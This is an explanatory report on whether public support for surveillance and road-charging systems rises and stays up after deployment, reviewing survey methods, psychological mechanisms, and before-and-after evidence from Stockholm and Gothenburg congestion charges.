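# Does public acceptance of AI systems ratchet once they are deployed?

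## What would it mean for acceptance to ratchet, and how could we tell?

A ratchet is a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn only one way. To say that public acceptance ratchets is to claim that once a government starts using cameras, facial recognition or an algorithm that makes decisions, people who had doubts get used to the system. Support rises, and it stays up even when people later have reason to object. A government that believes this claim has a motive to install a system before persuading the public to accept it.

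Most of the evidence concerns a handful of technologies. Closed-circuit television (CCTV) sends pictures from cameras in streets, stations and shops to a control room or a recorder. Automated enforcement uses cameras and software to detect offenses such as speeding or running a red light, and to issue fines. A license plate reader (ALPR in the US, ANPR in the UK) is a camera that reads and stores the plates of passing vehicles. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist in real time. Road charging is included partly because many schemes identify vehicles by camera and partly because researchers have tracked opinion about it from before launch to after. Van Wee, Annema and van Barneveld (2023), in *Controversial policies*, looked for before-and-after studies of support for disputed transport measures. They found too few for a systematic review, and most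 of those were about road pricing.

### Acceptance, resignation and two kinds of ratchet

Researchers distinguish acceptability, which is how people judge a system before it is in use, from acceptance, which is how they judge one that is already running. People have to guess what a system will do when they judge its acceptability, but by the time they judge acceptance they have seen at least some of what it does. For example, Schuitema, Steg and Forward (2010), in *Explaining differences in acceptability before and acceptance after the implementation*, questioned people in Stockholm before and after a 2006 trial of a congestion charge.

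A plain support-or-oppose question can miss resignation, which means putting up with a system because objecting seems useless, without approving of it. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) illustrates this attitude with a citizens' panel on a technique that turns fiber-optic cables into long vibration sensors. Some panelists saw growing surveillance as already under way. Others, especially in London, thought the technology added little to the surveillance they already had. The panel also raised the fear that the technology would become much harder to control once embedded. People with these views may well tick "neutral" on a form or stop complaining without approving of the technology, and an official who counts complaints would mistake that for acceptance. A panel discussion cannot show how common resignation is, but a survey could if it asked separately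 whether people approve and whether they think objecting would change anything.

An opinion ratchet is support that rises after deployment and does not fall back when conditions worsen or the original reason lapses. A policy ratchet is a system that stays or expands regardless of changes in public support. Evidence for a policy ratchet comes from contracts, budgets, statutes and camera counts as well as polls. Neither ratchet implies the other. A city can take down cameras that most residents like, and it can keep cameras after residents turn against them, because the contract has years to run or no official wants to be blamed for the next unsolved crime.

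### Four paths and a two-part test

After deployment, support can take four broad paths:

- It rises and holds.
- It rises and falls back, for instance when the novelty wears off or a scandal breaks.
- It stays where it was, with supporters and opponents both unmoved by the experience.
- It declines, because the system turns out worse than people expected or because they had not noticed it before.

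Only the first path fits an opinion ratchet, and only if support rose after the system went live and then did not fall after an event that gave people cause to reconsider. Such an event could be bad news about the system, such as a wrongful arrest or a leak of stored images. It could also be function creep, the use of a system for purposes beyond those for which the government introduced it, or the end of the emergency that justified the system. If support has risen but no such event has occurred, we can't tell from a survey whether that support would withstand one.

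The test does not identify the cause of a rise in acceptance. People may have noticed benefits, or they may have status quo bias, a preference for an arrangement because it is the current one.

### Designs that can show a change

Measuring a change in acceptance requires, at minimum, asking the same question in the same words before and after launch. Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, distinguishes two ways of doing this. In a repeated cross-section, pollsters ask a new sample of the same population each time, while in a panel survey they ask the same people both times. Only a panel shows who changed their minds, since support of 60% at both dates could mean that nobody did or that a tenth of the population switched in each direction.

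Either way, the difference between the two readings contains more than the effect of the system. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, break it down formally. For two separate samples, their result amounts to:

measured change = true effect + X + T + A + M

X is the difference in the kinds of people who answered at each date. T is everything else that happened in between, such as a crime wave or a change of government. A is anticipation, meaning that people already had the coming event in mind when they answered the first survey. M is any change in how accurately people report their views.

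Anticipation can distort the baseline for disputed systems, because the argument tends to peak just before launch. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* reports that heated debate over the city's charge made attitudes more negative, and that opinion shifted quickly once the trial began. A survey taken at the bottom of such a dip exaggerates the growth in acceptance, because some of it is only a return to where opinion stood before the debate. This is a reason to survey opinion several times before launch instead of once.

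A panel removes X, since the same people answer twice, but it introduces panel conditioning, in which the first interview may affect the second by making people think about cameras or tempting them to repeat their earlier answer. The risk looks modest in practice. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) concluded that conditioning was adding no significant error to the estimates from its own panel. Bertoli and colleagues note that waves close together raise the risk of conditioning, while waves months apart leave more room for outside events. People take time to get used to surveillance, so studies of it need long gaps, and outside events are usually the greater worry.

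Researchers can use a control area to separate the effect of the cameras from other causes of changing opinion. They pick a similar place without the cameras, ask the same question there on the same dates, and subtract the change in opinion there from the change in the place with the cameras. This works if opinion in both places would have changed by the same amount without the cameras. That assumption can fail because police tend to put cameras where crime is rising, and opinion there may already be changing differently. People in the control area may also work in the city with the cameras, or follow the same national controversy about them on television.

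### A worked example

Suppose a city installs facial recognition. In a random sample of 1,000 residents beforehand, 60% support it. A year later, 66% of a fresh sample of 1,000 do. For two independent samples of size n, with support p₁ and then p₂, the 95% interval for the change is:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With these numbers, the change is 6 points, plus or minus 4.2, or roughly 2 to 10. The interval excludes zero, so the rise is probably real. The margin is wider than the familiar "plus or minus 3 points" of a single poll because both surveys contribute error.

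In a control city without facial recognition, support might rise from 60% to 64% over the same year, again in samples of 1,000. The net effect of deployment would then be 6 − 4 = 2 points. Because four surveys now contribute error, the margin widens to about 6 points, giving an interval of roughly −4 to 8. The results are therefore compatible with a small loss, no effect, or a gain larger than the original 6 points. To separate a net effect of 2 points from zero, each of the four surveys would need about 9,000 respondents.

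Real polls are somewhat less precise than this arithmetic implies, because pollsters weight their samples to match the population. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* (2016) explains that weighting widens the margin. If weighting doubled the variance in the example, the interval for the first city alone would run from about 0 to 12.

A panel measures the change more precisely because it surveys the same people both times. Suppose that, in a panel of 1,000 people, 100 switch from opposing to supporting and 40 switch the other way. Support again rises from 60% to 66%, but the interval for the change narrows to about 4 to 8 points, since only the 140 people who switched contribute to the uncertainty.

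The second half of the ratchet test is harder to pass than it looks, because showing that support held means ruling out a fall as large as the earlier gain. Failing to detect a fall is much weaker evidence. Suppose the facial recognition system causes a wrongful arrest, and support in a new sample of 1,000 is 63%, down from 66%. The 3-point fall is not statistically significant, but the interval for the change runs from about −7 to +1 points. The data therefore fit no change in support and a loss of the whole 6-point rise equally well.

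### Asking people whether they have changed

Many polls survey people only once and ask how their views have changed. Axis Communications' *New research finds growing public comfort with video surveillance* is a recent example. Axis, which sells surveillance cameras, commissioned a fieldwork company to survey more than 1,000 American adults in July 2026. 58% said they were more comfortable with video surveillance than five years earlier (20% significantly, 23% somewhat and 15% slightly), 31% were neutral or unsure, and 11% were less comfortable. SecurityInfoWatch's *Public Comfort With Video Surveillance Grows, But Privacy Expectations Remain High* attributes the 58% to familiarity and perceived safety benefits, but asking people whether their comfort has changed cannot establish the cause.

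The vendor's interest is a reason for care, but the format of the question would be a problem no matter who paid for it. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, compared such self-reports with randomized experiments in which only some respondents saw a piece of information. One test used a sexual harassment allegation against Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota. Among Democrats, 87% said the allegation made them less likely to support Cornish, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. In the experiment, the allegation had almost no effect on Democrats, who already gave him little support, but lowered his support among Republicans by about two points on a seven-point scale. The self-reports got the direction wrong in 12 of 20 such comparisons, which makes them a poor measure of attitude change, even though some of the true effects were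 so close to zero that chance alone could easily flip the sign.

Graham and Coppock favor response substitution as the explanation. When people are asked how their view has changed, they instead report what their view is. When respondents could first state their level of support, the share reporting any change fell by 10 percentage points. A panel study by Walker and three colleagues found the same gap between reported and actual change after Donald Trump's felony conviction in 2024. The conviction had virtually no effect on his supporters' voting intentions, but when asked directly, about 60% of them said it had made them much more likely to vote for him.

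The Axis question invites the same substitution. Large majorities of the same respondents are comfortable with cameras now (78% for cameras in transit hubs). Someone who was content with cameras in 2021 and still is can easily express that by answering "more comfortable". Respondents may also misremember how they felt five years ago, though this can hide a real change as well as invent one, since some people who have changed their minds forget that they did. The 58% is reasonable evidence that many Americans are comfortable with cameras in 2026, but weak evidence that comfort has risen since 2021. Repeating a single 2021 question word for word would have given better evidence of a rise.

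### Wording, samples and uses

Two surveys taken five years apart can mislead if their wording differs. Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013) reports an experiment with 2,002 American adults, who heard different descriptions of a government program collecting phone and email data. Mentioning court approval raised support by 12 points, and mentioning anti-terrorism efforts raised it by 9. The most favorable description won 41% support and the least favorable 16%. A pollster who used the least favorable description one year and the most favorable the next would have found a 25-point rise even if nobody had changed their mind. Agiesta (2013), writing for the Associated Press, noted that very few pollsters had repeated their basic question word for word in the two months after Edward Snowden revealed the programs.

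A subtler problem is that people may judge an actual system differently from a hypothetical one. Every description in the Pew experiment concerned something the government might do, and every one drew more opposition than support. In another Pew survey from about the same time, 50% approved of the collection the government was actually carrying out and 44% disapproved. Pew Research Center attributed the gap partly to this difference, although it did not randomize that part of the wording. Before-and-after studies of deployment have the same problem, because the first survey is about a plan and the second is about a system in use. Adding a control area does not remove it, because people there are judging a hypothetical system both times.

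Samples also change. A pollster who switches from telephone to web between two surveys no longer reaches people without internet access, and may get franker answers from the rest. Quotas for age or sex do not reliably correct the resulting bias, and Bertoli and colleagues show that quotas make it worse under some conditions.

Finally, support for one use does little to predict support for another. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude surveys, reports that more than 80% of respondents backed risk-assessment technology for emergencies such as hurricanes, but fewer than 45% backed it for judging whether someone might commit a violent crime, and 36% for judging whether someone might break immigration law. A city that finds growing support for plate readers in stolen-car cases still knows very little about how the same residents would view giving the records to immigration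 officers.

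## Why might opinion change once a system is running?

Some mechanisms raise support for a system once it is running and others lower it, and most of them leave a recognizable pattern in survey data. The same rise in support can have different causes. After a city installs cameras, residents may find that the cameras bother them less than they expected, or they may give up objecting. The cause affects what would happen to that support after a scandal, or after the city took the cameras down.

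### A preference for what is already there

Experiments have long found a status quo bias, a tendency to favour whatever option is already in place. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students hypothetical decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students saw a list of options with none presented as the current arrangement. Others were told that one option was already in place, for example that the inheritance was already invested in a particular company's shares. Students generally chose an option more often when it was the current arrangement. The bias was weaker among people with a strong preference and stronger when there were more options.

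A common explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. People measure gains and losses from their current situation. Before a city installs cameras, a resident compares a loss of privacy with a gain in safety, and gives the loss more weight. Once the cameras are up, removing them would mean losing some safety to gain some privacy, so the same resident, with the same values, may want to keep them.

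The evidence for status quo bias has held up fairly well. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original decisions with two online samples of just over 300 Americans. They found the bias when people divided a highway safety budget, chose investments and chose between jobs. They found little sign of it when people chose a car's color, perhaps because changing a color costs nothing and carries no risk. Changing a city's policing is more like changing jobs, because it has costs and risks.

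If status quo bias causes the change in opinion, support should jump soon after launch while people's beliefs about what the system does stay the same. Committed opponents should change their minds least. Researchers studying Gothenburg's congestion charge concluded that status quo bias explained the rise in support there.

### Making peace with what has become real

Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, argues that people also persuade themselves to like what they cannot change. An unwelcome policy is easier to live with if its drawbacks seem small, so people play them down once the policy takes effect. Laurin tested this in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) by surveying people just before and just after three events.

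The first event was San Francisco's 2014 ban on selling plastic water bottles. Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban began and 50 the following week, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The later group liked the ban more. But on a yes-or-no question, samples this small would give the change a margin of error of about 23 percentage points either way, so the study is weak evidence by itself.

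A study of 248 smokers in Ontario had a better design. Laurin asked them how much of their smoking they did in places where the province was about to ban it, such as parks and restaurant patios. Two days before the ban, 127 of them answered again, and the other 121 did so two days after it. Those who answered before the ban gave about the same estimates as they had the first time. Those who answered after it recalled smoking less in the banned places than they had first reported, as if they had lost less to the ban. This is evidence that their memories changed, but it doesn't show whether they came to approve of the ban.

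The largest study questioned 621 Americans about Donald Trump's presidency in early December 2016, shortly before the January 2017 inauguration, and again in the three days after it. After the inauguration, people were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive as more negative. The same shift appeared among people who said they had learned nothing new about Trump, which Laurin takes as evidence that learning was not the cause. That inference depends on people knowing what changed their minds, which Graham and Coppock's experiments give reason to doubt. The ceremony and the burst of news coverage could also have caused the shift, and the study had no comparison group that missed the inauguration.

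Laurin concludes in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* that polls about a planned policy will overestimate the opposition that emerges once it starts. The three studies fit that conclusion for the first few days, but they cannot show whether the effect lasts for years, as it would have to for opinion to ratchet.

The effect also seems to depend on whether people think the policy is certain. In two experiments, *Reactance Versus Rationalization* found that people viewed a restriction more favorably if it was sure to take effect, but resisted the same restriction if there was some doubt that it would. If that holds for surveillance, people should rationalize a permanent camera network more than a pilot that the council could still cancel. Stockholm doesn't fit this idea well, because opinion there shifted quickly during what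 was officially a trial.

People can also start rationalizing a system before it launches. *Sour grapes, sweet lemons, and the anticipatory rationalization of the status quo* describes a survey of 288 people just before the 2000 American presidential election, in which researchers varied how likely each candidate seemed to win. People found an outcome more desirable when it seemed more likely, but only if they had a personal stake in it. A survey taken before launch but after a council has signed the contract may therefore already include some of the rise in acceptance that researchers hope to measure.

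Psychologists often explain rationalization by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with their behavior, but this theory is less secure than it used to be. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024) reports a test of its prediction that people who freely choose to write an essay against their own views will change those views more than people who had little choice. Among 4,898 people in 39 laboratories, the researchers found no significant difference between these groups, although both differed from people who wrote a neutral essay. This is a reason not to treat rationalization as settled, but it is only indirect evidence against Laurin's account, since residents rarely choose to have a camera on their street.

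Rationalization would appear in survey data as a small rise in acceptance within days of launch, even among people who have had no contact with the system. People would also rate its drawbacks as less serious than before. The rise should be smaller where people think they can still stop the system.

### Finding out that the costs are smaller than feared

The explanation most flattering to a government is that people learn from experience. They expect wrongful fines, misidentification or officers snooping on neighbors, and when months pass without any of it happening to them, they revise their beliefs and become more supportive.

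Testing this explanation requires survey data on what people expected beforehand and what they experienced afterwards. If learning is the cause, support should rise gradually, mostly among people who have dealt with the system, and as their beliefs about its drawbacks change. Drivers who pay a congestion charge, for example, get evidence about its effects every day.

People can learn much less from their experience of surveillance. Someone the police wrongly stop after a false match learns what harm the system can do, but thousands of others walk past the same camera and notice nothing. They may conclude that the system does little harm when the harm has fallen on a few people they will never meet. Residents also can't easily see who searches a license plate database. Experience may increase their support while giving them very little information.

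### Giving up

Nora Draper and Joseph Turow (2019) use the term "digital resignation" for the common feeling among people who want control over the personal data companies collect but feel unable to get it. They argue that companies encourage this feeling, for example through privacy policies that few people can follow. Draper and Turow write about companies, but people could easily feel the same way about a government camera, since avoiding the street outside their home is harder than refusing to install an app.

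Resignation and rationalization can both begin with the belief that objecting won't change anything. People who rationalize come to like the system better, while people who are resigned still dislike it. If people become resigned, complaints would decline, but a survey that measures approval separately would show no change in approval. Resignation is also a problem for anyone who treats acceptance as consent, because people can stop objecting to a system they still dislike.

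### Taking the law as a guide

People may also infer that a practice is right because it is legal. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, calls this the is-ought heuristic and argues that it can be reasonable. Most people don't have time to study the proper limits of police searches. If they think courts and legislatures usually get such questions right, they can treat the law as evidence of what those limits should be, much as they might assume a banned drug is dangerous.

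Volokh's example comes from the debate over American surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks. Lawmakers were considering whether to let the government track the email addresses people wrote to and the web pages they visited. About twenty years earlier, the Supreme Court had allowed similar tracking of the phone numbers people called. Both sides argued over whether the new powers resembled the old one, and few people questioned whether the old one had been right.

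Volokh expects the effect to be strongest on complex subjects, among people without firm views and where the public trusts the legal system. He acknowledges that these are conjectures, and evidence from other subjects is mixed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's decision in Roe v. Wade, while its decision legalizing same-sex marriage had a smaller effect on attitudes. If the effect occurred with cameras, a survey would show support rising mainly among people who trust the government and had no strong opinion before.

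People may come to accept a system without giving up the principle it is in tension with. In *System justification and democracy*, Vargas Salfate, Scheffauer and Gil de Zúñiga found that people treat current political institutions as part of the status quo, but not the core values of liberal democracy. A resident could similarly come to defend the local police cameras while caring as much about privacy as before.

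### When the next step becomes cheap

Another of Volokh's mechanisms requires no change in attitudes. Suppose 20% of voters oppose street cameras in principle, and 20% want cameras but no face recognition or permanent storage of footage. The other 60% would like cameras with both features. But in each of the two groups that like cameras, 30% think the cameras cost too much.

A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42% of the vote and fails. A proposal for plain cameras gets 56% and passes. Once the city has paid for the cameras, adding face recognition costs very little. The upgrade then gets 60% because, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cost-Lowering Slippery Slopes as Multi-Peaked Preferences Slippery Slopes* explains, the people who objected to the expense no longer have a reason to object. A proposal to remove the cameras would get only 40%.

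Polls on face recognition would show support rising from 42% to 60%, although nobody's view of surveillance had changed. Pollsters could detect this by also asking whether people would support face recognition if it cost nothing. In Volokh's example, 60% would say yes in both polls.

The example also shows how policy can ratchet even if opinion does not. Voters who wanted only plain cameras lose out, because their votes helped bring about the system they most opposed. The percentages are invented, and the result holds only if enough people object solely to the price.

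Problems with enforcement can have a similar effect. Volokh wrote in favor of red-light cameras that photograph both the plate and the driver, so that the driver pays the fine. Readers pointed out that drivers might wear hats and sunglasses to avoid being identified. People who had thought it unfair to fine a car's owner for someone else's driving might then support doing so, because letting offenders escape seems even worse to them.

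### Why support might fall

The simplest reason for a decline is that the system doesn't deliver what its promoters promised. Residents who expected fewer burglaries may see no change, and an official who oversold the cameras to win approval has made disappointment more likely. Volokh argues that, for new programs in general, voters gain confidence in a broader version if a limited one works and become more skeptical if it fails. Support would probably hold up for a while and then decline as the results come in, with the largest drop among people who had expected the most.

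Opinion can also turn against a policy because people have got what they asked for. Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares the public to a thermostat that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. The model is:

R = P* − P

Wlezien tested a model in which how much more of a policy people want is the amount they want minus the amount they already have. He applied it to American attitudes to government spending and found, for example, that support for more defense spending fell after defense budgets rose.

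Suppose residents on average want 500 cameras and the city has 200. Most will say the city needs more. If the city expands to 700, most will say it has too many, even though residents still want 500 on average. Surveys would show a sharp turn against cameras if residents were asked whether the city should have more or fewer, but might show no change if they were asked whether they support having cameras at all.

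The thermostatic model describes something close to the opposite of a ratchet, because when a policy goes further than people want, public pressure builds to cut it back. But this happens only if people notice how much of the policy they are getting. Defense budgets make the news, while many residents don't know how many license plate readers their city runs or who can search the records. Even when people notice, the policy changes only if officials respond.

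Function creep can reduce support too, but only once people hear about it. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, tested this in China in spring 2023 with 2,133 internet users, most of them under 40. Every participant read that cameras, phone tracking and COVID-19 health codes helped to catch criminals and control the virus. Some also read that the state used these tools to monitor citizens' daily lives, others that it had used them against particular people, and a third group read both. For example, officials had used health codes to stop people from withdrawing their own money from banks, and cameras to watch property owners who were acting together to defend their rights.

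All participants then rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). Compared with people who had read only about the benefits, those who read about both the monitoring and the misuse were less supportive of all four:

| Type of surveillance | Average rating, all participants | Drop after reading about both |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | about 3.35 | 4% |
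| Cameras in residential areas | about 3.30 | 5.4% |
| Tracking phone locations | about 2.7 | 11.6% |
| Analyzing phone use, including messages and searches | about 2.2 | 12.6% |

Chen and Zhan assigned the texts at random, so the drops are good evidence that the texts had an effect. But the drop for public cameras was small, and the average rating stayed well above the midpoint of 2.5. Someone who opposes phone tracking can evidently still be comfortable with public cameras. The experiment also measured reactions to a paragraph on a single date, and Chen and Zhan note that resistance could later give way to resigned acceptance, or grow if the state keeps adding controls.

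The ratings also suggest that people object to intrusiveness itself. Support was much lower for tracking individuals through their phones than for fixed cameras, even though everyone had read about the benefits. If people react to real systems the same way, support could hold steady after a city installs cameras and fall years later, when the city adds software that tracks individuals. Researchers who ask only about "cameras" would probably miss the drop.

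Chen and Zhan's results are compatible with Volokh's example, in which expansion wins a majority, because the people in each case object to different things. Volokh's swing voters like surveillance but object to its cost, whereas the Chinese participants read about officials using surveillance against ordinary citizens. A cheap upgrade can win over people who objected to the cost while losing people who previously trusted the system.

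### Status quo bias works in both directions

Status quo bias is the mechanism that most resembles a ratchet, but it favors whatever is in place, including the absence of cameras. Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrate its size with an election between two candidates who would split the vote evenly if neither held office. They estimate that if one were the incumbent, that candidate would win 59% to 41%. In a race between four evenly matched candidates, the incumbent would get 38.5% of the vote instead of 25%.

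These figures fit a simple rule: about 18% of the people who would otherwise choose something else stick with the status quo. The election is only a metaphor, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser stress, and applying the rule to cameras stretches it further. But it helps to show what the bias can and can't do. Let s be the share of residents who would choose cameras if neither option were the current arrangement. Then:

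support without cameras in place = 0.82 × s

support with cameras in place = 0.82 × s + 0.18

Installing the cameras raises support by 18 points, and removing them lowers it by the same amount. If s is 50%, support goes from 41% to 59% and then back to 41%.

Suppose a scandal reduces s from 50% to 40% while the cameras are up. Support still falls, from 59% to about 51%, but the bias preserves a bare majority. If the city removes the cameras anyway, the bias starts to work against them, and support drops to about 33%. To win a majority for bringing them back, s would have to rise above 61%.

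Car insurance is a real example of this symmetry. Xiao and colleagues describe a 1993 study in which most drivers in each of two American states kept the arrangement they already had. Pennsylvania drivers had a full right to sue after an accident and could give it up for a lower premium, but 75% kept it. New Jersey drivers had a limited right and could pay more for the full one, but only 20% did.

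Status quo bias alone predicts inertia, not a ratchet. A ratchet needs something that works differently when a system is removed than when it is introduced. Learning might do this, because people remember what they learned from a camera system after it is gone, but they remember bad experiences as well as good ones. Equipment might also do this, because a city that switches its cameras off but leaves them on their poles can turn them back on cheaply.

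Removing a system is therefore a useful way to test these explanations. If status quo bias is the main influence, support should fall after the city removes the system, whereas the thermostat model predicts growing demand for its return. None of the experiments described here tracked opinion when a system was removed, so the last column of the table below is deduced from how each mechanism works.

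| Mechanism | After deployment | After a scandal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo bias | Support jumps, but beliefs about the system's effects don't change | Support falls, but from a higher level | Support falls by about as much as it rose |
| Rationalization | Support rises slightly within days if the system seems permanent | Support falls if people now think they can stop the system | People play down what they have lost, and support falls |
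| Learning that costs are small | Support rises gradually, mainly among people with direct experience | Support falls if the scandal reveals costs people had missed | Much of the gain remains |
| Resignation | Complaints decline, but approval doesn't rise | Little visible reaction, unless objecting now seems useful | People express their dislike more openly |
| Law as a guide | Support rises among trusting people without firm views | Support falls if trust in the government falls | Support falls, because people take the repeal as a guide too |
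| Cheaper next step | Support rises for upgrades, but not for surveillance in principle | The cost advantage remains, even if other objections grow | Support for a restart stays higher if the equipment is still there |
| Disappointed expectations | Support declines as results fall short | Support falls further | Support stays low |
| Thermostat | Demand for more falls | No change unless people now want less surveillance | Demand for more rises |
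| Function creep | No change until people hear about the new use | Support falls, especially for intrusive systems | Distrust may remain and make a return harder |
| Backlash against intrusiveness | Support falls when an upgrade starts to track individuals | The most intrusive uses lose the most support | Support for the remaining system recovers if the intrusive part is gone |

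## What did before-and-after studies of road charges and street cameras find?

Support for congestion charges in Sweden rose steeply after drivers began paying them, but support for new street cameras slipped in most of the British neighborhoods where researchers tracked it. These are the two best-measured cases, and both involve cameras, since the Swedish system reads each passing car's license plate to bill the owner.

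### Stockholm

In 2002 Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised voters that there would be no road tolls in the next term. The party then broke that promise because it needed the Green Party's support to govern nationally, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of a congestion charge in the city. Before the trial, 39% of newspaper articles on the subject were negative and 3% were positive.

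The trial began in January 2006. Drivers paid the equivalent of 1 to 2 euros each time they crossed a line around the inner city on a weekday. Traffic across the line soon settled about 22% below its 2005 level. The authorities stopped charging before a referendum that September. In the referendum, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charge, and the authorities brought it back permanently in 2007.

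Between 2004 and 2011, researchers asked residents in six separate surveys how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. The transport economist Jonas Eliasson compiled the answers in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*:

| Survey | Would vote yes, leaving out the undecided |
|---|---|
| 2004, trial planned | 43% |
| 2005, just before the start | 34% |
| April 2006, four months into the trial | 53% |
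| December 2007, charge permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | 67% |
| 2011 | 68% |

*The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017) reports that support in the city had passed 70% by 2013. Some of the surveys covered the whole county and others only the city, but city residents were only about 3 points more favorable, so this difference can't account for much of the rise. The choice of baseline matters more. Support doubled from its low point in 2005, but it rose by 25 points from 2004, before the worst of the dispute. During the trial, support was only 10 points above its 2004 level.

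Changes in how much people thought the charge reduced congestion, and in how often they paid it, explain only a minor part of the rise in support. Eliasson sorted respondents into 12 groups by these two measures and calculated what would have happened if each group's support had stayed at its 2004 level and only the sizes of the groups had changed. This accounted for little of the rise because support had grown within every group. Among people who thought the charge had some benefits, support went from a low of 35% to a peak of 77%. Among those who thought it had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Even among drivers who paid often, it rose from 15% to 53%.

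By 2010 and 2011, belief in the charge's benefits had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level, and more people than ever said it had no effect on congestion, but support did not change. This is the closest thing in the Swedish data to an opinion ratchet, since many people no longer thought the charge served its original purpose and still wanted to keep it. However, the charge was still serving that purpose, as the actual reduction in traffic held steady over these years. And nothing happened before 2013 that would have tested support the way a scandal tests support for a surveillance system.

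Eliasson offers a different explanation, which he admits is partly speculative. Few people have a settled view on using prices to share out road space, so when asked, they borrow their attitude from something more familiar. They tend to dislike the charge if it reminds them of a tax or a toll, and to like it if it reminds them of environmental policy. A borrowed attitude can change quickly when the public argument changes, as it did in Stockholm, where the share of positive newspaper articles rose from 3% to 42% once the trial was under way.

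Status quo bias only partly fits this record. As it predicts, support jumped while beliefs about the effects barely changed. But it also predicts that the strongest opponents would be the slowest to change, and in Stockholm the share who would "certainly" vote no fell from 46% in 2005 to 16% by the end of 2007.

The months without the charge also fit poorly with the idea that people favor whatever arrangement is current. If they did, support should have dropped once the roads were free again. In the April survey, support was 53% across the county, and so perhaps 56% in the city. The city then voted 53% in favor while the charge was off. That is a small dip at most, although a survey and a ballot are hard to compare. Residents also knew that their vote would decide whether the charge came back, so many may not have thought of it as gone.

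### People who forgot that they had changed their minds

Between the 2005 and 2006 surveys, the share of all respondents who intended to vote yes rose from 30% to 49%, so at least 19% of residents must have switched to supporting the charge. In the 2006 survey, 29% said they had become more positive, which is plausible because some existing supporters had probably become more enthusiastic. But when researchers asked again in December 2007, only 13% said they had become more positive during 2006.

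So even if everyone in that 13% had switched sides, about a third of the people who came to support the charge no longer reported having done so. The surveys reached different people each time, so we can't identify any resident who forgot, and the 2007 survey covered only the city. But the gap is too wide for those differences to explain easily.

Stockholm drivers also underestimated how much their own driving had changed. Their answers about how much less they drove imply a 5% to 10% cut in private car trips across the line, but the actual cut was about 30%.

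### Separating status quo bias from everything else

Gothenburg, Sweden, introduced its own road charge in January 2013. Researchers sent a postal survey to a random sample of adults in November 2012 and to a new sample a year later, and got 1,582 and 1,426 replies. Excluding undecided respondents, the share who would vote for the charge and the transport projects it paid for rose from 33% to 50%. The margin of error on the change is roughly 4 points, so the rise is too large to be sampling error, but it could be misleading if opinion moved differently among the people who didn't reply, about 60% each time.

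Hess and Börjesson (2017), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, used these answers to work out where the rise came from. In simplified form, their model is:

inclination to vote yes = a + b × attitudes + c × self-interest

The four general attitudes are concern for the environment, approval of taxation, concern for equality, and approval of using prices to ration scarce things. The surveys measured them through statements that had little to do with the charge, such as whether it would be fair to sell places on a crowded ferry to whoever would pay. Self-interest covers how often a person pays the charge and how much they value saving time. The weights people give to attitudes and self-interest are b and c, respectively, and a is whatever inclination remains after accounting for both.

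The rise in support came mostly from a rise in a, the general inclination to say yes. Hess and Börjesson call this change "status quo acceptance". Changes in the attitudes, the weights and the self-interest term explained little of it, so support mostly didn't rise because people became greener, because green views began to count for more, or because drivers found that the charge cost them less than they had expected. Average agreement that motor traffic threatens nature, for instance, was 4.5 out of 7 in both years. A comparison between cities gave a similar result. People in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, formed their opinions in much the same way as people in Stockholm but were less favorable.

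Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, examined the causes of the rise in support in Gothenburg in more detail. They also considered people's views on how the city spent the money and whether people had come to see the charge as a different kind of policy. Some of these factors contributed, but status quo bias was the main cause. None of the rise came from benefits turning out larger than people had expected.

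Nobody measured status quo bias directly. The researchers used the term for whatever the factors they measured did not explain. Rationalization would leave the same unexplained remainder, since people can talk themselves into liking the charge without changing their views on taxes or the environment. So would some kinds of resignation, if people tick "probably yes" because voting no seems pointless. The Gothenburg studies make a good case against learning about benefits as the cause, but they are weaker evidence for any one of the remaining psychological explanations.

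The rise was 17 points in Gothenburg and 19 points in Stockholm (between 2005 and April 2006), close to the 18 points that Samuelson and Zeckhauser's figures imply. This may well be a coincidence, because hypothetical investment decisions are very different from road tolls.

### A lost referendum and a later fall

In September 2014, 55% of Gothenburg's voters voted to abolish the charge, but in a poll taken just afterward, 51% said they supported it. Börjesson and Kristoffersson don't know why the two results differ. The 22% of poll respondents who were undecided may have leaned toward voting no, or supporters may have been more willing to answer the poll.

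The charge stayed, and all the established parties had come to accept it. Politicians had tied the charge to a package of national transport grants, the largest of which was for a rail tunnel called the West Link. In January 2015, less than four months after the vote, the peak charge rose by 22% to raise money for the package. A poll in March 2016 found that support for the charge had declined. The tunnel had also become unpopular, and one official estimate put its benefits at less than half its cost.

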